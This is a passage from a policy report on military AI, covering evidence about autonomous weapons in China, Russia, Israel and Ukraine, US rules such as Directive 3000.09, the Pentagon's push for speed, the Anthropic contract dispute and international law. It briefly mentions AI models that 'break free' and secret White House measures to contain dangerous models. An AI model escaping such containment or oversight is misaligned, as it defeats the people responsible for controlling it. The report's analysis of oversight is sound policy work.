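The PLA's requests leave it unclear whether it wants swarms that operate without any human input. A system designed to need little human intervention may still need some, and one that controls 80 aircraft might exist to let one officer supervise them all. One request allowed for feedback from either a human or a software agent. China's defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, but nobody outside can check that promise. The lack of a request for a swarm that would break it isn't reassuring, because the PLA would be unlikely to advertise for one.

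Public displays give limited evidence of what military AI can do. At a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, but showed them destroying a missile launcher only in an animated film. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets got most of the attention at Beijing's parade in September 2025. An aircraft shown at a parade may be only a model, and even a real one doesn't show how its software behaves when an enemy jams its radio.

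Pentagon officials nevertheless concluded that their own combat-drone programme was behind China's. Officials are usually reluctant to admit this, which makes the claim more credible, but a rival's lead has also long been used to argue for a larger budget. Their claims deserve most weight where documents from China independently support them, as with the development of swarms, and much less where they depend on knowing what a commander would let a swarm do.

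### Russia and the Lancet

According to the *New York Times*, humans piloted Russia's Lancet attack drones at first, and the drones have since gained autonomous targeting features. Two US officials said that Russia is building Lancets that can circle and pick targets autonomously.

Following a target and choosing one are different abilities. Suppose a Russian operator marks a howitzer on his screen, and the drone keeps following it after Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link. Software steers the drone to a target that a person chose. Now suppose the operator sends the drone over a wood and tells it to attack any artillery it finds. If the drone mistakes a tractor for a howitzer, nobody is there to stop it. The drone is an autonomous weapon, in the sense used here, only in the second case.

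Investigators have trouble telling from battlefield evidence whether a drone chose its own target or only tracked one that an operator had chosen, because a video of the final dive would look the same in both cases. A drone that hits a moving vehicle after losing its link to the operator has probably tracked it without help, but the operator may still have selected the vehicle beforehand. Investigators who recover a wreck can look for a processor powerful enough to recognise targets, but they would also need to know what software it was running. Intact software would be better evidence, as would testimony from Russian operators or a series of strikes on targets that no operator could have seen.

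The officials said only that Russia was building such drones, which could mean a prototype that has never flown in combat. There is a decent case that Lancets can do some of their own targeting, but the claim that they choose whom to attack rests on two unnamed officials whose evidence is not public.

Moscow's statements are a poor guide to its military AI capabilities. Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would rule the world. In 2014, Russian military planners had set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. The goal is good evidence of what they wanted, but it doesn't show what the army actually had by 2025. An unmanned armed vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed targets.

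US officials also thought that Russia was ahead in building facilities that could produce advanced drones. They may well be right, and factories are easier to observe from outside than software. But evidence that Russia can make many drones is not evidence that it can make drones that choose their own targets.

### Israel and Ukraine

Israel has gone beyond experiments. Besides Lavender, it has a second decision-support system called Gospel, according to Probasco and colleagues. It is more urgent to find out how often such systems recommend the wrong target, and how carefully officers check the recommendations, in Israel than in China, where most of the public evidence concerns things the army has only asked for.

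Ukraine has a decision-support system called Delta, and its forces began the war with hobbyist racing drones that eventually became more lethal than artillery. Some of these drones have gained autonomous capabilities, according to the *New York Times*. This makes it more plausible that Russia could add similar features to the Lancet, since Ukraine is poorer and used improvised equipment. It also means that a state doesn't need a large secret laboratory to add autonomy to a weapon.

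### Looking for a hidden general-purpose project

A secret state project to build a frontier model would be a much larger undertaking than any of this. The nearest thing to a census of such projects comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to build artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. The survey updated one from 2017, and GCRI says that an improved method helped it to find more projects the second time, so the difference between the two counts may not all be growth in the field.

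GCRI's report *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) relied on openly published information and already cautioned that the projects might differ from how they appeared in it. For example, most of the corporate projects did not state that they were trying to make a profit, although many presumably were. A laboratory could just as easily leave out funding from a defence ministry, so any count of projects with military ties that relies on published information is a minimum.

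The method would miss a covert project, which would publish no papers under its own name and have no website, and whose staff might never use the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in public. The 72 projects are good evidence that many groups were openly pursuing the goal in 2020, but they don't show how many were pursuing it in secret. A low number of military projects on the list is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of secret ones.

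CSET's later counts cover purchases rather than laboratories, but they provide a more recent clue. McFaul and Bresnick wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, China's most capable models come from its leading commercial laboratories, not its government. The PLA's behaviour fits this, as one of its laboratories asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adjust an existing model but far too few to train a frontier one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

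As in the American case, this reliance on commercial models suggests that the Chinese army has nothing much better of its own. But the units that post public requests may not know about a secret project, and such a project would not buy its chips on a public website. The evidence therefore makes a superior Chinese state model unlikely but does not rule it out. This report has no comparable purchase records for Russia.

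### What is established, probable and unknown

| State | Established | Probable | Unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The PLA is buying a wide range of AI from state and private suppliers, and wants tools built on commercial language models. | It is developing swarms that need little human direction. It has no state-built model better than the commercial ones. | Which systems it has adopted, how well they work, what its classified contracts cover, and whether it would let a swarm attack unsupervised. |
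| Russia | It has set ambitious goals for autonomy and tested an unmanned armed vehicle in Syria, with poor results. | Some Lancets can carry out part of their targeting without an operator. | Whether a Lancet has ever chosen its own target in combat. |
| Israel | Its military has deployed AI decision-support software. | Such software affects which targets officers consider. | How often the software is wrong and how closely officers check it. |
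| Ukraine | It has used cheap drones on a large scale in a real war. | Some of these drones have autonomous functions. | How much those drones decide without an operator. |

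## What safety rules bind military AI inside these states?

The United States has safety rules for military AI, some of them published, so it is not literally "without safety rules". But the rules cover some kinds of military AI much better than others, and since January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders have treated several of them as obstacles. China and Russia have published principles, but outsiders can't tell whether any binding rules put those principles into effect.

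### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center, note that the Congressional Research Service does not read this as requiring a person to approve each shot. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, possibly hours before it fires.

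Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that finds and attacks missile launchers by itself. Before formal development starts, the drone needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to confirm that it will finish its attack within a set time and area, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, that there are plans for realistic tests, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

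The drone needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. This time the reviewers look at test results, training and whether operators have a clear way to switch the drone's functions off. If the Air Force later makes a substantial change to the drone's algorithms, or wants to use it against very different targets, the drone has to go through both reviews again.

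This process is demanding on paper, but a lot of military AI never enters it. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from the senior reviews, though they still need testing. It does the same for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, and for non-lethal systems that disable equipment. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed drones, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore does not apply to the NSA's use of Mythos to look for holes in foreign networks, and probably does not apply to Maven when Maven only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under the directive.

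The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on intentions. A weapon qualifies if the military does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode, even if it could. This matters for drones whose software could pick targets but whose operators have orders not to let it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that loose use of these categories can lead to "dangerous oversights in deployment".

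The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The section on testing has no such waiver. According to Toh and Ayoub, Congress has required the Pentagon since 2025 to report each waiver to the defence committees, with the reason and how long it will last.

Outsiders don't know whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed a senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after months of questions about whether this was still true, the Pentagon declined to comment on individual systems. The United States may have built no weapon of the relevant kind by 2019, or every candidate may have fitted an exemption. Either way, there was no track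 record by which to judge how strict the reviewers would be.

### Who checks a secret weapon?

The directive applies to every organisation in the Department of Defense and does not exclude secret programmes, so an autonomous drone inside a special access programme needs the same approvals as one in the open budget. The directive does not bind the CIA, which is outside the department.

The people who review these weapons are all insiders. The Department of Defense created a working group to advise the senior reviewers, drawn from its own policy, legal, testing and military staffs. Its members may well be conscientious, but they work for the same secretary who wants the weapon. Congress gets reports on waivers and could ask for more, and the few leaders who hear about the most secret programmes could ask about those, but the public can't find out whether any of this happens.

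It isn't clear how long the 2023 text will last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by late November. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to what binds the department, although officials may be working from a draft.

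### The ethical principles and the 2024 memorandum

Under five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles are not legally binding by themselves, but the Pentagon can write them into contracts and directives. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with them.

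The principles have been hard to enforce even in unclassified work. Toh and Ayoub describe how the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies, turned them into worksheets for suppliers in 2021. A year later the unit found that companies tended to leave out sensitive information and basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department didn't have the staff or tools to check the answers and depended on companies "to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit took the guidelines off its website. The suppliers had also agreed to take part, so this was probably an easier test than a secret programme would be.

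The broadest set of rules was National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. It covered AI in national security systems, except autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including software that Directive 3000.09 did not cover, such as tools for identifying targets. Its accompanying framework banned a short list of uses and required agencies to keep an inventory of "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a terrorist. Agencies had to assess the likely effects of these high-impact uses, test the systems and reduce bias.

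An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for a year if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and could keep renewing the waiver. Agencies didn't have to show Congress the inventory. The memorandum covered secret programmes, but the agency running a programme decided whether it had complied, and no outside body checked. The memorandum was a borderline case under the definition of a safety rule used here.

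Trump's memorandum of June 2026 immediately rescinded it, along with the guidance issued under it. The White House gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. It also announced a classified annex on the same timetable, so some of the new rules will be secret.

The June memorandum keeps much of the language of safety. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the intelligence and defence chiefs had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. Agencies must also prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That may be right about privacy, but nobody can judge how well the memorandum guards against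 accidents without seeing the testing methods, which officials may classify too.

### "Speed wins"

The Pentagon's current attitude to risk is clearest in the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, sent to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He told them that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins", and ordered them to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, so Hegseth was telling the military to tolerate some systems that don't quite do this.

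He listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of those policies, though the sentence is badly written and could also mean that he wanted to remove whatever delays testing. He also told officials to approach trade-offs involving risk "as if we were at war".

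Hegseth set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on its face the memorandum means the board could waive the senior reviews, although the directive leaves that decision to the deputy secretary. Lawyers might dispute this, but an official who wants a weapon quickly can at least ask the board for a waiver as well as the deputy secretary.

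Hegseth also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This is understandable, since a year-old model may be much worse than a new one. But each new version can fail in new ways, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's software to be tested again after changes, to make sure that its safety features still work. A targeting assistant that runs on a commercial model is not necessarily a weapon system, so it may not be retested in this way.

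Hegseth told his staff to measure mainly how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions. He did not ask for a count of errors or near misses. Future funding will depend mainly on the figures for use and impact, which gives programme managers a reason to put a tool in front of more people and little reason to report that it gave bad advice. The Department of War also ordered managers to accelerate projects listed in a classified annex, so the pressure for speed extends to secret programmes.

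Hegseth has since applied the same approach to weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to a Pentagon release, which the St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay in approving these weapons as an operational risk. They should generally finish legal reviews within ten days, and they don't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses permission must record the reason and send it to a task force, but the release mentions no such duty for an official who grants it.

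Not all counter-drone weapons use AI. Those that do will often be supervised systems defending a base, which Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews matter more for them. There is a reasonable case for hurrying, because a base without drone defences is also dangerous and repeating an identical test wastes time. The Pentagon says nothing in the policy authorises compromises to public safety. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a material change, because a small software update can alter a system's behaviour in ways its users don't expect.

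The Pentagon has continued to tighten some rules while loosening others. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a sensible instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and teams must keep a record of the models they used.

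### Fewer testers

Testing rules have little effect without staff to run or check the tests. The Pentagon's director of operational testing judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and his office can oversee both secret and open acquisition programmes. Under Directive 3000.09, he also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and monitoring them in service. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

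Congress may not accept this proposal. But Toh and Ayoub wrote in March that the Pentagon had already sharply reduced its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of harm to civilians. Each armed service will still test its own weapons. But the central office was valuable because it was independent of the programmes it judged, and a secret programme has few other independent critics.

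Cutting testers and cutting staff who study civilian harm make different accidents more likely. Testers might discover before a war that a drone confuses buses with lorries. Staff who study civilian harm might discover from real strikes that officers trust a targeting tool too much, which a test of the software alone would never show. A military that loses both groups has fewer ways to learn that it is repeating a mistake.

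Demand for testing is likely to rise. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The government may be making up for some of this in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" approach to AI. Secrecy can be justified, because a description of how a company contains a dangerous model would also help someone trying to get around the containment. But it is not publicly known whether the measures bind anyone or cover the copies of models that run on military networks. The measures are therefore only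 weak evidence of a safety rule, though they are fairly good evidence that officials were worried.

### What Congress might write into law

So far the American rules have mostly been orders that a new administration can withdraw. The draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy, could change that. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June that would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law. Operators would need a way to intervene or stop the system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also bar AI systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

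If this became law, Hegseth's board could not waive the reviews, because it has no authority over requirements set by statute. The repository might matter even more, because it would record failures that nobody is now required to count. The Senate committee endorsed autonomous weapons and told the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so it was not trying to slow the Pentagon down.

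The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive after considering many of the same issues. The two committees' leaders were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The firm statutory requirement so far is the much narrower one from 2025, under which the Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives a review.

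### Anthropic's two conditions

With so few laws in place, a company's terms of use might serve as a substitute, but the Pentagon wants contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic barred it from using the company's models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Toh and Ayoub trace the confrontation between Anthropic and the Pentagon to the reported use of Claude in the American attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth's January strategy had already made a clash likely. It required the Pentagon to use only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to its contracts for AI services.

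Anthropic refused to sign contract changes that removed the two conditions. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented, and it banned the company's products from its own work.

In June, the White House responded to the quarrel with a memorandum that sets general policy. Officials must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can allow exceptions of up to a year, for instance for testing or mission-critical work. The NSA's experiments with Mythos would fit an exception, though the public does not know whether the agency has one.

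The government has a serious argument. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that could switch off a military system during a war would itself be a hazard. It is also awkward for soldiers to follow different limits for each company's model. If the country wants a limit on autonomous weapons, Congress is the right body to impose it.

However, this argument works only if Congress does so. "Any lawful use" is only as strict a standard as the law itself, and American law has almost no rules on how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. Anthropic's condition filled part of this gap for a time, but only for its own models. It was binding in the sense that it was in a contract and the company was willing to lose business over it.

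Anthropic's terms still failed as a substitute for law. The company could not see what the military did with its model on classified networks. A buyer that disliked the terms could also go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. Lawsuits are a weak remedy, because a court can decide whether the government has punished a company lawfully but is unlikely to make the Pentagon keep buying a model on the seller's terms. By its own account, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude in war by November.

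The two conditions did have some effect. The Pentagon took months to move its work to other models, so the refusal hurt both sides. Liang also attributes the recent wave of Senate bills to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, of which this dispute was the most public. A supplier can therefore delay a government and draw attention to what the government is doing, which may help if legislators then act.

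### China and Russia

American leaders often justify loosening their own rules by pointing to rivals who supposedly have none. The White House asserted in a June memorandum that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum gives no evidence for this. American intelligence agencies may have some, but there is too little public information to confirm or refute the claim.

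In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China's foreign ministry called on states to keep weapons under human control and to make sure that people could suspend them at any time. A committee under the science ministry had published ethical norms that September, which also tell developers to keep AI controllable. Neither text names an officer who must approve an autonomous weapon or sets a penalty for fielding one that hasn't passed its tests. Both are closer to the Pentagon's ethical principles than to Directive 3000.09. Russia's best-known text, the code of AI ethics that Russian companies signed in October 2021, is weaker still as a military rule because it is voluntary and covers only civilian uses.

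The Chinese and Russian armies may still have internal rules for AI, such as classified testing standards. Any army that handles explosives needs safety regulations. The short deadlines in the Chinese army's purchase requests leave little time for testing, but many of those requests were for prototypes.

Researchers inside the Chinese system have published work on DeepSeek's faults, which is still the best evidence that anyone there cares about reliability. But criticism in a journal doesn't bind the military. There is no comparable public evidence about the Russian army's engineers.

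The United States has published its rules for military AI, but that doesn't show that its rivals have none. Outsiders can read the American directive, but they can't tell from it whether anyone has applied it to a particular weapon. Nor can they tell whether China has applied any rules to a particular weapon. The American system does give them more chances to find out, since journalists can sue for copies of contracts and senators can write to demand answers.

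### Do commanders need rules to want reliable weapons?

The military has a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that unreliable weapons are useless to the people who have to fight with them. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle has wasted a warhead and may have given away its unit's position, and one that turns on its own side is worse than no drone at all. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of updating Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official under Biden, told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he is not as worried about possible changes to it, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. He knows the rule and its users better than most of its critics do. (He still thinks Congress should take the chance to guarantee human judgement in decisions about force.)

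There is evidence for his view. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from American start-ups made frequent errors in Ukraine, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Ukraine has made only limited use of them. When the US Navy struggled to control drone boats in an exercise off California, it halted operations for safety reasons. The software problem came to light, and the supplier, Anduril, said it later fixed the fault. In both cases soldiers or sailors could see that the equipment wasn't working and had strong reasons to act.

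But the incentive is weaker when the user can't see the failure. An operator can see a jammed drone fall out of the sky, but when a targeting tool identifies the wrong man, the strike looks like a success unless somebody investigates. In Gaza, according to Toh and Ayoub, inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants' identities and locations informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians.

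The incentive to demand reliability is also weaker when mistakes harm other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit used to strike 20 targets with one mistake, and a tool that is right 95 times in 100 now lets it strike 200 with ten mistakes. The error rate is unchanged and the unit is much more productive, but people living near the targets face ten times as many mistaken strikes. The commander isn't necessarily callous, but he sees no drop in reliability.

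Rare disasters are another problem, because experience in the field mainly teaches people about frequent faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 hours of use, most commanders will never encounter it, and each of them will honestly report that the system works. But a cyber tool that spreads beyond its target, or a drone swarm that mistakes an exercise for an attack, might do enormous damage the first time it fails. Somebody has to look for rare, serious faults deliberately, and that is much of what an independent test office is for.

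Commanders and the public may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It told officials to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but its directive contains no figure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts this kind of vagueness with practice in the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. He proposed this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry doesn't make numerical limits impossible.

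Khlaaf and Myers West fear that talk of an AI race is lowering the standards that military systems must meet, and that AI companies with products to sell are helping to decide how safe those systems must be. Starr was writing about civilian power stations, and an army at war will reasonably accept more danger than people living beside a reactor. But a commander needs to know a system's failure rate to trade speed against safety sensibly, and testers need a standard to judge the system against.

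## Do international rules reach secret military programmes?

A government can scrap its own safety rules quickly, as the Trump administration did when it rescinded Biden's memorandum. Leaving a treaty is slower and more public, so international rules could in principle restrain a military that has loosened its own. These rules apply to secret weapons, but most of them govern how soldiers use weapons in war, and none lets a foreign government inspect a military AI programme to check whether it complies.

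### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that govern fighting. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons. They apply whether or not the weapon is secret.

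But these duties are poorly suited to accidents. The law mainly covers a commander's decision to attack, judged on what he could reasonably have known. If a drone passes its trials and then kills the passengers of a bus it mistook for an army lorry, nobody may have broken the law. If a cyber tool spreads beyond its target during a peacetime test, this law doesn't apply because there is no armed conflict.

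One international rule applies while a weapon is still being developed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It requires states that are party to the protocol to determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. The United States still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous ones.

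Each state reviews its own weapons. The reviewers are usually lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces, sometimes advised by engineers and doctors. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its conclusion, or even to tell other parties that it has done a review. Only a minority of parties have said publicly that they have a regular procedure. The silence is understandable, because a proper review describes what the weapon can do, how it fails and what the army intends to attack with it.

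Suppose the Chinese army is developing a swarm that picks its own targets, in a programme it has never announced. Article 36 applies in full, so the army must review whether using the swarm would be lawful. An army lawyer might study the test results carefully, conclude that commanders can lawfully use the swarm at sea but not over a city, and file a secret opinion. He might instead write two paragraphs just before the deadline, or there might be no lawyer at all. Officials in Washington could not tell these three cases apart.

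The review is also narrower than a safety test. Lawyers judge whether the weapon is lawful, and they consider its reliability only where that affects lawfulness. For example, a weapon that nobody can aim properly is indiscriminate. To judge this for a machine-learning system, they need good test data from conditions like those of the coming war, so a country that cuts its testers also weakens its legal reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a "means or method of warfare", but a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports almost certainly doesn't.

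The protocol created a fact-finding commission, which can investigate alleged serious violations. It cannot inspect weapons programmes, and it needs the consent of the states involved. Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

### Why civilian AI law leaves armies out

Unlike Article 36, the European Union's AI Act provides for outside regulators, compulsory documents and fines. But its Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This is the "little clause" that Hinton complained about. It applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor working for a defence ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry.

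The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption a little. If an army lends its drone-tracking software to the police for a football match, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must also meet the Act's requirements for that model. But once engineers have adapted a copy for a classified network and only the military uses the resulting system, Europe's regulators have no authority over it.

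The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty exempts defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments can also exempt activities that protect their national security interests, which can include the work of intelligence agencies, provided these activities respect international law.

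Europe's legislators deliberately left military AI out of the AI Act, explaining in the preamble that public international law was the more suitable framework. This is reasonable, since an army at war can't follow civilian rules such as those for selling software to hospitals. But it leaves military AI under a body of law that has no regulator.

### Voluntary commitments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The declaration is more useful for preventing accidents than the law of armed conflict is, because it covers a system's whole life. Endorsing states say they will do legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems rigorously and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. American officials wrote the first draft, and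 these commitments are close to the Pentagon's own principles. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it gives no state the right to check whether another has kept its promises.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have produced similar promises, but fewer states backed the latest than either of the earlier two. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted more than 50 countries behind the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 behind the one from Seoul in 2024. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), only about a third of the countries there agreed to its declaration at first. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The list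 later grew to 45 countries, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). It includes Ukraine, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel. RSIS notes that each of the earlier statements had the support of the United States, China or both.

The REAIM document is fairly sensible, though some states are absent from it. It invites governments to test each system for its intended uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and train people before deploying it. It covers decision-support systems, which most talks about "killer robots" leave out, and recommends that they support human judgement rather than replace it. It also mentions that artificial general intelligence could outpace the methods for testing it.

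However, the document says that states should share information about their policies and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security", and explore visits to one another's facilities on the same condition. A government that wants to hide a programme can say that national security forbids sharing and still comply with the document. The incident reports are also for a state's own use, so if Germany learns that a type of target-recognition software fails in fog, nothing obliges it to tell France.

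The American and Chinese leaders have made only one commitment together, and it is the narrowest. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was one sentence in the accounts of their meeting, with no definitions and no means of checking compliance. It covers only the final decision, so a president could keep complete control of that decision and still act on a false warning from an AI system that reads satellite images. Neither leader promised anything about such systems. The commitment is still worth having, and both governments can repeat it without revealing anything secret, which may be why they agreed on it.

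### The Geneva talks

The main attempt to write binding rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted this treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

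No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where most governments favour rules on autonomous weapons. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 164 states backed the first resolution on these weapons in November 2023. The 2025 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots, asked parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026 a committee of the Assembly went further and called for negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as saying that 163 states supported that call. Support has held up as the requests have become more ambitious, but these resolutions are not legally binding.

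A group of government experts did the drafting and held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. An early version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), said that states should do legal reviews and repeat them after any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. Repeat reviews would help with software that changes every month. The text also encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices", while allowing for national security and companies' commercial secrets.

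By August 2026 the draft had become quite demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for testing in realistic and varied conditions and for targeting functions that were adequately predictable and reliable. It also required that people be able to trace and explain what a weapon did. The ICRC called the testing and reliability provisions essential and urged states to keep them.

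Some of this was cut in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The cuts matter to anyone worried about accidents, because the lost terms concerned whether a weapon works as expected and whether anyone had checked before the war.

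In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting, the group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador, describes what the experts agreed on. Humans must exercise control and judgement so that attacks comply with the law, and states should act to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. It must also be possible to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, which could indirectly bring back some testing.

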